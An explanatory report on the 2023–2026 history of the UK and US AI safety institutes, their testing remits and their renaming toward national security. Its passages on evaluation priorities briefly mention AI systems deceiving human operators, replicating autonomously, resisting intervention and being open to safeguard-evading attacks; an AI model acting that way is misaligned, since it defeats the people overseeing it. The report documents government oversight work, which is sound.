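# The turn of the UK and US AI safety institutes toward national security, 2025 to 2026

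## What the two institutes were set up to do, November 2023 to January 2025

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies the risks they pose. The British and American governments each announced one in early November 2023. The UK AI Safety Institute (UK AISI) was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. The UK body became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, the US body became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June, and both governments presented the change as a turn toward security. The old names are a poor guide to how big a turn it was, because much of the early testing already dealt with weapons and cyber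 attacks.

### What the institutes test, and how

Both institutes existed mainly to test frontier models, a loose term for the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. An evaluation is a structured test of what such a model can do, or of how well its safeguards hold. techUK (2024), the trade association of the British technology industry, described the techniques the UK AISI planned to use. In red teaming, experts try to break a model's safeguards. Agent evaluations measure how well a model works semi-autonomously with outside tools such as databases. Human uplift evaluations measure how much a system could improve a bad actor's ability to do real-world harm, compared with the other tools that person has. A chatbot that recites a textbook passage on pathogens may look alarming and still give almost no uplift, because the textbook was already available.

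Pre-deployment testing is evaluation by an outside body before a developer releases a model. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the British institute's founding paper, argues that a government should do this testing because most evaluations of the most advanced systems took place inside the companies that built them, and nobody outside could verify the results. Ministers also argued that only governments can run tests that touch on national security, because these require very sensitive knowledge. That argument gave security work a special standing within the institute's remit from the start.

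The institutes relied on voluntary agreements for access to models, and developers had no legal duty to grant that access.

### From taskforce to institute in the UK

The UK AISI grew out of a taskforce that Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and his technology secretary announced in April 2023. It was called the Foundation Model Taskforce and then the Frontier AI Taskforce, according to *National Institutions for AI Safety*, a newsletter article by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. Sunak promised a permanent institute on 26 October 2023. He said it would explore all the risks, from social harms like bias and misinformation to the most extreme ones (UK government, *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, 2023).

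The institute opened a week later, on 2 November, as the first international AI Safety Summit closed at Bletchley Park. The UK government's press release, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, covers almost the same range of risks. The institute would test models before and after release and study risks from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI completely, which ministers described as the most unlikely but extreme risk. Ian Hogarth, who had chaired the taskforce, stayed on as chair. The taskforce's research team became the core of the institute, while its other two jobs (finding uses for AI in the public sector and strengthening British AI capabilities) remained with DSIT as policy work.

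This remit was wider than the agenda of the Bletchley summit. The UK government had chosen two areas for the summit, misuse by bad actors and loss of control, and had added that it did not mean to minimise the wider societal risks. So the government chose to include bias and misinformation in the institute's mandate just after setting them aside for the summit.

The founding paper gave the new body a mission "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI, and three functions. The institute would evaluate advanced AI systems, carry out foundational safety research, and help governments, companies, academics and the public exchange information. Its early evaluations were likely to cover four areas:

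- Dual-use capabilities, meaning those that could help malicious actors. The government listed cyber-crime, biological and chemical science, human persuasion, large-scale disinformation campaigns and weapons acquisition.
- Societal impacts, the effects of AI on people and institutions that need no hostile actor. The list ran through psychological impacts, privacy harms, manipulation, biased outputs and reasoning, effects on democracy and trust in institutions, and systemic discrimination.
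- System safety and security, which meant finding out how far existing safeguards could stop a determined attacker, and whether anyone could steal or exploit a model's weights (the numerical parameters that determine its outputs).
- Loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer reliably oversee, correct or stop an AI system. Here the testers would look for the ability to deceive human operators, to replicate autonomously and to adapt to attempts at intervention. They might also track whether people could use AI systems to build more powerful ones.

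The categories overlap. Persuasion is on two of the lists, once as a weapon and once as a social effect, and a test of whether a chatbot can change people's minds could serve either purpose. The methods differed too. The government expected to study societal impacts partly after release, from usage data and incident reports, whereas testing whether a model helps with a pathogen or a network intrusion requires only the model and some experts. A new institute in a hurry to test the next generation of models before launch could start these tests much sooner.

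The research plans focused more on societal issues than the testing plans did. The projects the government suggested included techniques for finding bias in training data, ways to involve more people in decisions about how developers build models, and methods for reducing the filter bubbles that personalised assistants might create. It also suggested a process for academics and the public to report harms from AI systems already in use.

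The UK government's 2023 paper defined AI safety as understanding, preventing and mitigating harms from AI, whether deliberate or accidental, including physical, psychological, social and economic harms. It defined AI security more narrowly, as protecting AI systems themselves from attack, disruption and theft. Both were in scope. Under these definitions, a terrorist who uses a chatbot to design a weapon is a safety problem, while someone who steals the chatbot is a security problem. An institute could therefore work almost entirely on terrorists, hackers and hostile states in 2024 and still fit the word "safety" in its name, the word at issue in the later renaming.

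Ministers also limited the institute's role. It was not a regulator, and it would not take responsibility for release decisions or certify any system as safe. It was meant to be an early warning system, though the government conceded that its tests might not reveal the full extent of what a model can do.

By February 2024 the UK AISI had about two dozen researchers and 22 partner organisations, according to its *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*. Around then, in its third progress report, the institute also announced that pre-deployment testing had begun and that Chris Summerfield, a professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford, was joining to lead work on societal impacts. His appointment put resources behind the societal part of the institute's remit.

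The first public results came in May, from tests run in April on publicly available models. The UK AISI's *Fourth progress report* (2024) lists four domains for these tests, none of them societal impacts: cyber, chemical and biological, safeguards, and autonomous systems. By October the institute had reported results on four large language models and conducted several pre-deployment tests. Officials then told the news service MLex that it had tested 16 models in its first year (Hersey, 2024, *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year*), so the public results cover only part of its testing. But TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) also describes security testing, by teams in which AI researchers worked alongside national-security officials to check whether new models could help with biological and chemical attacks, among other dangers.

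### The American institute and its executive order

The basis for the US AISI was the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. The order was broad. It opened with a list of harms that included fraud, discrimination, bias, disinformation, worker displacement and risks to national security. It also set out eight guiding principles, including that AI must be safe and secure and that AI policy must advance equity and civil rights.

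The technical core was narrower and concerned "dual-use foundation models", which Biden defined as broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the national economy, public health or safety. Such a model might, for example, substantially lower the barrier for non-experts to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enable powerful offensive cyber operations, or evade human control through deception or obfuscation. Loss of control thus entered American policy alongside weapons and hacking. Bias was not among the examples, though Biden's definition of red teaming included discriminatory outputs as one kind of flaw testers might look for.

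Biden assigned most of the standards work to the Secretary of Commerce, acting through the director of NIST, with a deadline of 270 days. NIST was to write guidance on generative AI to accompany its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. It was also to draw up guidelines for red teaming and start work on benchmarks for AI capabilities that could cause harm, such as those in cybersecurity and biosecurity.

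The U.S. Department of Commerce's *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023) announced the institute two days after the signing. The institute, within NIST, would support the department's duties under the order. It would help develop standards for the safety, security and testing of models and for authenticating AI-generated content, and provide environments in which researchers could evaluate emerging risks and, more vaguely, "address known impacts". The law firm Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) gave a fuller summary the same day, which included mitigating algorithmic discrimination and enabling privacy-preserving AI among the institute's specialities. Neither is in the department's announcement, so the social side of the American remit rested more on the executive order's principles than on any specific instruction to the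 institute.

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo chose Elizabeth Kelly as the first director and Elham Tabassi as chief technology officer (U.S. Department of Commerce, *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*). NIST summarised the institute's 2024 strategic vision in two principles: beneficial AI depends on AI safety, and AI safety depends on science. The problems the vision identified were mostly about measurement: frontier AI had no standardised metrics, testing and validation methods were underdeveloped, and coordination within and between countries was limited.

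Kelly was more specific in June 2024. Her slides are the second half of a presentation shared with Tabassi (Tabassi 2024, *AI Innovation Lab*). Under "testing", she listed a new government capability to test frontier models directly, with an "initial focus on capabilities that could pose a threat to national security". The rest of her plan covered guidance on testing and on detecting synthetic content, and research on mitigations and on interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its outputs. The slides show that, at least in testing, the US AISI put security first under Biden, seven months before the change of president.

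The institute had a consortium of more than 280 organisations from industry, academia and civil society. The consortium's five working groups covered risk management for generative AI, synthetic content, capability evaluations, red teaming, and safety and security. Neither discrimination nor civil rights was the named subject of any group, although risk management for generative AI could include both.

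In August 2024, NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. Each memorandum set up a framework for the US AISI to receive major new models before and after their public release, and to work with the company on research into how to evaluate capabilities and safety risks and how to mitigate those risks. The US AISI also planned to give the companies feedback on possible safety improvements, in close collaboration with the UK AISI. NIST referred to "a range of risk areas" and did not confine the work to security.

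The *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, which Biden issued on 24 October 2024, made the US AISI the government's main point of contact with private AI developers for voluntary testing. The institute was to lead unclassified pre-deployment tests of risks from cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons and system autonomy. The memorandum assigned nuclear risk to the Department of Energy and classified testing of offensive cyber capabilities to the National Security Agency. Within 180 days, the US AISI was to seek to test at least two frontier models before release for their capacity to aid cyber operations, speed up the development of biological or chemical weapons, behave maliciously on their own, or automate the building of other models that could do these things.

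The memorandum also covered rights. The tests would address privacy, discrimination and bias, freedom of expression and the safety of individuals "as appropriate". Biden also asked for guidance on societal risks, such as the use of models to harass or impersonate people. But the 180-day deadline for actual tests applied to the security list, so an official with a small team would have had little doubt that those tests came first.

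In November the US AISI set up and chaired the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which brought together the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the National Security Agency, ten of the Energy Department's national laboratories and the National Institutes of Health. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, its members would develop evaluation methods together and run joint risk assessments and red-teaming exercises. The work would cover nuclear and radiological, chemical and biological, cyber, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities, but not societal risks.

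The announcement coincided with the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Governments had formed the network at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and the Biden administration was to host its members in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November, as GZERO Media's *National safety institutes — assemble!* reported. The network had ten such bodies by then, according to the UK AISI's *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year*. They planned to discuss how to measure and mitigate AI risks, and the British hoped that getting used to working together would help governments respond if models approached agreed danger thresholds.

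### Money, staff and the missing legal power

In January 2025, TIME put the British institute's public funding at £100 million ($127 million), around ten times the US AISI's budget, which implies about $13 million for the American institute. The ratio is rough because the British figure was an initial investment in the taskforce, not one year's spending. The UK government had also promised to maintain the taskforce's 2024–25 level of funding every year until the end of the decade, provided the institute could show it still needed the money.

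The staffing figures are patchier. The UK AISI had 23 technical researchers early in 2024 and more than 30 by May, and it wanted 50 to 60 by the end of the year. So its technical team probably numbered in the tens at the end of 2024, at or below that target. For the US AISI, Tabassi's presentation gives only Kelly's description of a team from frontier labs, academia and government, with offices in San Francisco and Washington. A year after the executive order, the U.S. Department of Commerce reported that it had "established, staffed and stood up" the institute.

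Neither body could compel a developer to share a model. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records that ten companies and research labs, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, joined governments at Bletchley in backing cooperation on safety testing. The Independent noted at the time that the agreement was voluntary, and Sunak thought binding requirements would probably come later. A year later, the UK AISI still had no basis in statute, though Hersey reported a promise of legislation. Jackson (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that the American memoranda were not legally binding either.

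One provision of Executive Order 14110 did have legal force. It used the Defense Production Act, which lets presidents direct industry for national defence, to require developers of the largest models to report information to the government, including the results of their own red-team tests and the measures they took to protect model weights. Until the Commerce Department set its own criteria, the requirement applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies could comply in full by sending documents, and the provision did not require them to give the US AISI a model to test.

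This dependence on goodwill may have favoured security work. A developer can hire its own people to look for biased answers, but it cannot easily hire people with access to secret intelligence about weapons programmes. The two governments could offer the help of such people in return for early access to models. This is an inference, because the founding documents do not describe the arrangement this way, but it fits the order in which the testing developed.

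### How much was already about security

Later claims of continuity rest on this first year. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, written under the new name, describes the institute as having evaluated frontier systems since November 2023 "across domains critical to national security and public safety". That fairly describes the first published tests but omits much of the original remit. The government had made societal impacts one of four evaluation priorities, and the institute had hired a research director for them. An institute that drops a subject before publishing any test results on it still loses the work it had planned or under way.

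The table compares the risks that the two governments initially named with those covered in the UK AISI's first published results, from May 2024. The American column draws on Executive Order 14110 because the Commerce Department's announcement was too general to name most of these risks. A "no" in the last column means only that those first results did not cover the risk.

| Risk area | Named in the UK founding paper, November 2023? | Named in Executive Order 14110, October 2023? | Covered in the UK AISI's first published tests, May 2024? |
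|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber attacks | Yes, as a dual-use capability | Yes, including in NIST's tasks | Yes |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Yes, as a dual-use capability | Yes; biosecurity also in NIST's tasks | Yes |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Not by name | Yes, with nuclear test tools left to the Energy Department | No |
| Weak safeguards and stolen models | Yes | Yes, through developers' duty to report | Safeguards only |
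| Loss of control | Yes | Yes, in the definition of a dual-use foundation model | Yes, through tests of autonomous systems |
| Persuasion and disinformation | Yes, persuasion under two headings | Disinformation, in the statement of purpose | No |
| Bias and discrimination | Yes, as a societal impact | Yes, in the guiding principles | No |
| Privacy | Yes, as a societal impact | Yes, in the guiding principles | No |
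| Psychological harm | Yes, as a societal impact | Not in the guiding principles | No |
| Fraud | Not by name | Yes, as a societal and consumer harm | No |

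## The UK renaming of February 2025

In the second week of February 2025, the British government refused to sign an international declaration on AI in Paris. Three days later, in Munich, it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said the institute's work would stay the same. On the same day, his department announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, although bias had been in its remit since 2023.

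### The Paris summit

The AI Action Summit met in Paris on 10 and 11 February. JD Vance, the American vice president, spoke on the second day, three weeks after Donald Trump returned to the presidency. Vance (2025), in *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, told delegates that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, "which was the title of the conference a couple of years ago". He said that American AI would remain the world's gold standard and America the partner other countries preferred. He warned that too much regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He also said that AI had to stay free of ideological bias and that nobody would turn American AI into a tool of censorship. The administration, he said, wanted AI to create jobs for American workers.

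Vance returned to censorship when he criticised the European Union's Digital Services Act, a law on how online platforms handle content. He accepted that governments should stop predators from reaching children online, but he thought it was quite different to stop an adult from reading an opinion that a government regards as misinformation. Vance used "bias" to mean political slant, whereas the British government had mainly meant discriminatory outputs and reasoning when it put bias on the UK AISI's list of topics in 2023. By 2025, a minister who used the word without explanation could be understood to be talking about either fairness or censorship.

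The summit's declaration committed its signatories to an open, inclusive and ethical approach to AI. *France's AI Action Summit*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, counts 61 countries and regional blocs that signed, including France, China and India. The UK and the US did not sign, and they seem to have had different objections. A British spokesperson told the BBC that the government agreed with much of the text but thought it offered too little practical clarity on global governance and said too little about "harder questions around national security" (BBC, *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*). The Law Gazette noted that the US gave no official reasons, but CSIS cites reports that the Americans disliked the emphasis on multilateral action and the references to inclusivity and diversity.

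Few observers were satisfied with the British explanation. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body on the social effects of AI, told the BBC it was hard to pinpoint what in the declaration the government disagreed with. Downing Street denied that it was following Washington, saying "This isn't about the US, this is about our own national interest". The government also pointed out that it had signed other agreements at the summit, on sustainability and cybersecurity.

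### What Kyle announced in Munich

Axios (2025) reported the new name on 13 February, citing unnamed sources, and quoted a statement by Kyle calling AI "a technology we need to supercharge, not suppress". Kyle announced the name the next day at the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting on defence and foreign policy.

The government explained the change in four texts. Two appeared on 14 February: Kyle's speech, *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, and a UK government press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. On 24 February, Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, and his written statement, *AI Security Institute* (2025), went to both Houses of Parliament.

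Kyle opened the speech with optimism about AI and the growth it could bring, and then listed harms already under way. State-sponsored hackers were writing malicious code with AI, criminals had stolen $25 million with live deepfakes on a video call, and some people had used AI to help plan violence. He then described what the institute's scientists study: whether AI can help someone develop chemical or biological weapons or carry out cyber attacks, and how it could undermine human control.

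He cited the institute's own results as evidence. In 2024, models had performed at PhD level on sets of chemistry and biology questions for the first time. The testers had also found that every model they examined was vulnerable to attacks that evade its safeguards. The safeguards finding is more worrying, because a high score on a question set is weak evidence of uplift on its own. The questions test knowledge, but making a pathogen also requires laboratory skill.

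Kyle said more about loss of control than the institute's new name would suggest. He cited the 2025 International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led, and warned that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them. He said that losing oversight of advanced AI would be "catastrophic" and had to be avoided at all costs. The press release does not mention this subject, so a journalist who relied on it alone could reasonably have concluded that the institute had dropped it.

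The table sets the four texts side by side.

| | Munich speech, 14 February | Press release, 14 February | Letter to Onwurah, 24 February | Written statement, 24 February |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fraud and child sexual abuse | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Risks from AI systems themselves | Yes, at length | No | Yes, briefly | Yes, briefly |
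| Wording on bias and speech | Scientists "are not looking into" speech or "deciding what counts as bias" | Institute "will not focus on" them | Institute "will not focus on" them | Work "doesn't centre on" them |
| Another home for work on bias | None given | None given | Two departmental programmes | The same two programmes |
| Testing of models from any country | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Public expectations as a reason | Yes | No | Yes | No |

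Kyle's main addition to the institute was a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing and domestic security. Its first named subject was the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse. Ministers had announced earlier that month that they would outlaw the possession of AI tools built for this purpose. Kyle told the conference that reports of such material to the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds and removes it, had quadrupled in a year. The team's work gave the institute a new subject. The founding paper of 2023 had listed cyber-crime among the institute's concerns but had not named fraud.

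Kyle also tied the institute more closely to the defence and intelligence side of government. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, which belongs to the Ministry of Defence, would help assess what frontier models can do in sciences with both civilian and military uses. On cyber attacks, the institute would draw on the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cyber security. The press release and both texts of 24 February name a third partner, the Laboratory for AI Security Research, but don't explain what it and the institute would do together. It is unclear how much of this was new. In Munich Kyle spoke of the defence laboratory in the future tense, but in the letter to Onwurah he described an existing collaboration that would continue.

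He also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed". He probably had Chinese models in mind, since he had mentioned the Chinese developer DeepSeek near the start of the speech and introduced this instruction by praising American companies for taking security risks seriously. The government would share the results with allies but could not discuss them in public. Informing the public had been one of the institute's founding tasks, but the public would now get less information, at least about these tests.

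The renaming left much about the institute unchanged. Kyle did not announce a larger budget, a legal basis for the institute or a power to demand access to models in any of the four texts. He assured the audience in Munich that testing was "not a barrier to market access". That was already the position in 2023, when ministers decided that the institute would not be a regulator.

### Whether the work would change

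In the press release, Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change" and, in the same sentence, promised a "renewed focus". A few paragraphs earlier, his department had said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It is unclear whether these statements are consistent.

Kyle's statement that the institute's work would not change cannot be literally true, because the institute was setting up a new team with the Home Office. He presumably meant that the existing tests of weapons, cyber and safeguards would continue as before, and nothing else in the four texts contradicts that.

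The exclusion of bias is harder to reconcile with continuity, and whether it was a change depends largely on what "focus" means. An institute can study a subject without focusing on it. The UK AISI's first published tests, in May 2024, did not cover bias. If "focus" means the main effort, Kyle was announcing no change, because bias had never been the institute's main effort. Of the four texts, the written statement comes closest to this reading. In it, Kyle told Parliament that the new name reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on".

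That reading is doubtful because it makes the exclusion almost meaningless, and governments seldom put meaningless sentences in press releases. The wording also changed over the ten days. On 14 February the UK government wrote that protecting national security and protecting citizens from crime "will become founding principles" of its approach to AI, starting that day. By 24 February they would "continue to be a driving principle". The government was now describing as existing policy what it had earlier announced as a change. Critics had complained in between, though nothing on record connects their complaints to the new wording.

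The exclusion was also narrower than it sounded. None of the four texts mentions "societal impacts", the heading under which the government had put bias in 2023, so Kyle left open whether the institute could still study persuasion, privacy or psychological harm. His promise to protect people from those who would use AI against "our institutions, democratic values, and way of life" could easily cover a hostile state's disinformation campaign. It is unclear what he meant by excluding freedom of speech, because the founding paper had not listed it among the institute's subjects. The closest subjects in that paper were disinformation campaigns and effects on democracy. Kyle may have meant that work on misinformation was now off limits, or he may have been disowning work the institute had never done.

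The best evidence that the renaming mattered came from David Meyer of Fortune. In *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (Meyer, 2025), he pointed out that the institute had invited grant applications on the manipulation of public opinion by AI, and on the danger that AI in transport or emergency services would reinforce social biases. It had also hired a research director for societal impacts. "Won't change" was a fair description of the institute's model testing, which had not yet produced a published result on bias, but it was wrong about the remit, because Sunak had put bias into the remit in 2023 and Kyle had now taken it out.

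### First reactions

The early news reports focused on this contradiction. McKeon (2025), in *Rebranded AI Security Institute to drop focus on bias and free speech*, set Kyle's assurance beside the department's exclusion of bias and free speech, and noted that the institute's remit already included crime and security, along with societal impacts and autonomous AI.

Ian Hogarth, who stayed on as chair, defended the change as continuity. "The Institute's focus from the start has been on security", he said in the press release, describing the criminal misuse team and the closer partnership with the national security community as the next stage of that work. He was well placed to know the institute's focus, but his statement leaves out the rest of what the government had asked it to do.

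Speaking for the Ada Lovelace Institute, Birtwistle said in The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* that he was "deeply concerned that any attention to bias in AI applications" had been cut from the AI Security Institute's scope. He argued that the government had promised to deal with a range of harms through the AI Security Institute, and that it was now unclear whether it had any other plan for them. He also thought neglect would be bad politics, because scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and the UK showed how inaction could turn the public against AI. He told Meyer that he read the decision as a signal that the government no longer saw bias and discrimination as a priority.

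Andrew Dudfield, head of AI at the fact-checking charity Full Fact, called the decision "another disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations in AI development". Earlier that week, he had warned that Britain could lose its credibility on trustworthy AI by refusing to sign in Paris. He told The Independent that if the government stopped looking at what data goes into AI models, it would leave the choice of that data to the most powerful internet platforms.

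GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* collected less formal responses. The Register, a technology news site, joked that people were now free to enjoy racist AI as long as they kept it away from terrorism and sex crimes. Commenters on the institute's LinkedIn page complained that safety covers more than security.

Some reports overstated the change. Meyer wrote that the institute no longer appeared to be focusing on AI running amok, and Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'* said it was dropping "the risks of AI" along with bias and free speech. These are understandable readings of the press release, which omits loss of control, but they are hard to maintain after the speech. Later official descriptions of the institute's work also included loss of control. In October 2025, Lloyd (2025), a government minister in the Lords, listed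 risks from autonomous systems as part of that work in *AI Security Institute*, along with cyber, chemical and biological risks and criminal misuse.

When Meyer published, the government had not answered his question about who would now monitor bias in AI. Kyle answered it in his letter ten days later by pointing to two programmes in his department. The Fairness Innovation Challenge supported the development of solutions to bias and discrimination, and the department's work on AI assurance was meant to ensure that organisations across the economy adopt AI safely and responsibly. This only partly answers Birtwistle's question about another plan, because Kyle did not claim that either programme would test frontier models for bias before their release, as the institute had been in a position to do.

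### Why the government changed the name

Kyle and his colleagues publicly gave several reasons for the renaming, and commentators added one that the government has never accepted. The reasons are compatible, so it is useful to ask how much each contributed to the decision.

Hogarth, and Kyle in his written statement, said the new name described work the institute was already doing. The tests published in 2024 support them, but the renaming also came with a list of excluded subjects and a new team, neither of which was needed to make the name accurate. The government's account has also changed. In February 2026 Onwurah, who had received Kyle's letter a year earlier, asked the AI minister Kanishka Narayan why the institute had been renamed. *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026), an uncorrected transcript from the Joint Committee on Human Rights, records his reply.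 Narayan said AI increasingly had national security implications and that the government wanted these "front of mind" as the institute concentrated more of its work on them. He was describing a shift in priorities, whereas Kyle had told Parliament that the priorities had not changed. Narayan added that the name had probably helped to attract certain kinds of talent. His evidence should not count for much, because the decision was made before he took office and he warned the committee that his information was second-hand.

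Kyle justified the exclusion by saying that scientists should stay out of politics. In Munich, he said of the institute's staff, "They are not politicians – nor should they be," and argued that the change matched what most people would expect of such an institute. He appealed to public expectations again in his letter to Onwurah, but cited no poll or consultation in either place.

Kyle's argument was only partly right. People disagree far more about what counts as a biased answer than about whether nerve agents are dangerous, and a government laboratory that published scores for political slant would soon attract press coverage. But measuring how often a model gives worse answers to one group of people than to another is ordinary scientific work. Deciding how much of a difference to tolerate is political, as is deciding how much help with chemistry a chatbot may give. The institute had always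 avoided such decisions by leaving release to others, and Kyle could have applied the same rule to bias and let the scientists measure it.

The growth agenda has the most documentary support. The government put "unleash growth" in the title of the press release, in which Kyle described the changes as "helping us to unleash AI and grow the economy". A month earlier, the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) had suggested that AI could be the "single biggest lever" for its five missions, especially economic growth. McKeon adds that Prime Minister Keir Starmer had written to ministers telling them to make AI adoption and growth a top priority. Kyle also said security would support growth, because businesses will use AI only if they trust it, and they will trust it only if somebody is dealing with the risks.

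The agreement with Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, belongs to this agenda. Kyle and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed it on 13 February, and the government published it when it announced the institute's new name. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) is voluntary and not legally binding. It mostly concerns using AI to improve citizens' access to government information and services. It also covers scientific research, support for start-ups, the supply chain for advanced AI, and data from Anthropic's Economic Index, which tracks how people use Claude at work. Under one clause, Anthropic and the institute continue their research on "the capabilities and security risks of AI systems".

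Kyle's department was therefore seeking Anthropic's help with public services while its institute tested Anthropic's models. A critic could fairly ask whether the department would welcome an awkward test result. The memorandum does not show that the company asked for any change to the institute, and it commits the government to protecting privacy and building trust in the services it plans. Anthropic was later chosen to help build an AI assistant for GOV.UK, the government's website, starting with advice for job seekers. The department published a similar memorandum with OpenAI in July 2025, as the press release had led people to expect.

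The goal of economic growth explains why Kyle presented security as a help to business and promised that testing would not block anyone from the market. It explains less well why bias was dropped. If adoption depends on trust, a benefits system or recruitment tool that discriminates also threatens adoption, as Birtwistle argued in citing the scandals over biased systems.

The explanation most popular with journalists was that Britain was falling into line with the new American administration. Meyer thought the institute's revised mission appeared to be part of a strategy of moving "into lockstep" with Trump. The circumstantial evidence for this is good. Kyle spoke three days after Vance, in the same week that Britain and the United States both refused to sign the Paris summit declaration. The word "safety" was already out of favour in Washington, where some members of Congress wanted to remove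 it from the US AISI's name too. Kyle's limits on the institute's work also roughly matched the distinction Vance had made in Paris between protecting children and restricting speech. This explanation also accounts most easily for the mention of freedom of speech, which was outside the institute's remit but was something the Americans had just criticised Europe over.

There is also indirect evidence about motive from the delay of the government's AI safety bill. The government had promised that the bill would oblige companies to submit frontier models for testing before release, but it failed to appear in early 2025. *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* (Jackson, 2025) cites a Guardian report in which anonymous Labour sources said ministers were holding the bill back to please the Trump administration. Onwurah said that her committee had asked the science minister whether the delay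 was a response to criticism from Vance and Elon Musk. The department replied that it still intended to legislate. A government willing to delay a law for the sake of good relations with Washington would probably also be willing to rename an institute, but this is only an inference, since the sources were not talking about the institute.

Other evidence suggests that US influence was limited. Vance's speech is very unlikely to have caused the change, because the plan appears to be older. The Anthropic memorandum, signed two days after the speech, already uses the name "AI Security Institute", and setting up a joint team with another ministry takes more than a few days. Any influence from Washington must have come earlier and more generally, through Trump's return to office. Some of Kyle's remarks in Munich, especially his warning about losing control of advanced AI, would have been out of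 place in Vance's speech. In Paris, the British had also complained that the declaration contained too little on national security, which is consistent with the government having its own security agenda.

The new name suited Britain's later relationship with the United States. In a subsequent technology agreement, the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding* with the British government, the two countries agreed to advance the partnership between their renamed institutes "towards a shared mission to promote secure AI innovation". Britain benefited from this, but that does not prove it changed the name for that reason.

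On this evidence, growth and the institute's existing security work are enough to explain the new name and the new team, but not why Kyle went to a security conference to announce what the institute's scientists would not study. His own argument for this, about scientists and politicians, is weak as it stands. Another possible explanation is that he wanted to keep the institute out of a quarrel with Washington. This is an inference, but it also makes practical sense, because the UK AISI depended on American companies for voluntary access to their models, and the American government was about to decide what to do with the institute's closest partner.

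## The US recasting, January to June 2025

Donald Trump revoked the executive order behind the US AISI on the day he took office, and the institute's director left about two weeks later. In the following months, journalists learned of planned dismissals that might have ended the institute, and NIST reportedly rewrote its agreements with the institute's outside research partners. On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He kept its security testing and added duties that the British government had not given the UK AISI, including resisting foreign regulation of American technology.

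### The end of Executive Order 14110

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, President Biden's order on AI, on 20 January, within hours of taking office. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) cancelled 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda, including this one. Trump justified the cancellations by attacking diversity programmes, border policy and "climate extremism", but gave no reason specific to AI.

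Three days later, in the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025), Trump described some existing AI policies as barriers to innovation and wrote that the country must develop AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". He made it national policy to sustain and enhance America's "global AI dominance". He told his advisers on technology, AI and national security to review everything that agencies had done under Biden's order, and told the agencies to suspend, revise or rescind anything that obstructed the new policy. He also asked for an action plan within 180 days, and the administration published it in July.

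The clearest legal effect was on developers, whose duty to report safety test results to the government ended along with Biden's order (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, 2025).

The US AISI itself survived. Trump did not mention it in either order, and Meyer's *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency* (2025) noted that the revocation did not undo its creation. The Commerce Department had set up the institute, and its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic were voluntary, so neither the institute nor the agreements depended on the reporting duty. The institute's consortium of outside organisations also had a legal basis separate from Biden's order. NIST's invitation to join, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), linked the work to the order but cited existing statutes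 as its authority.

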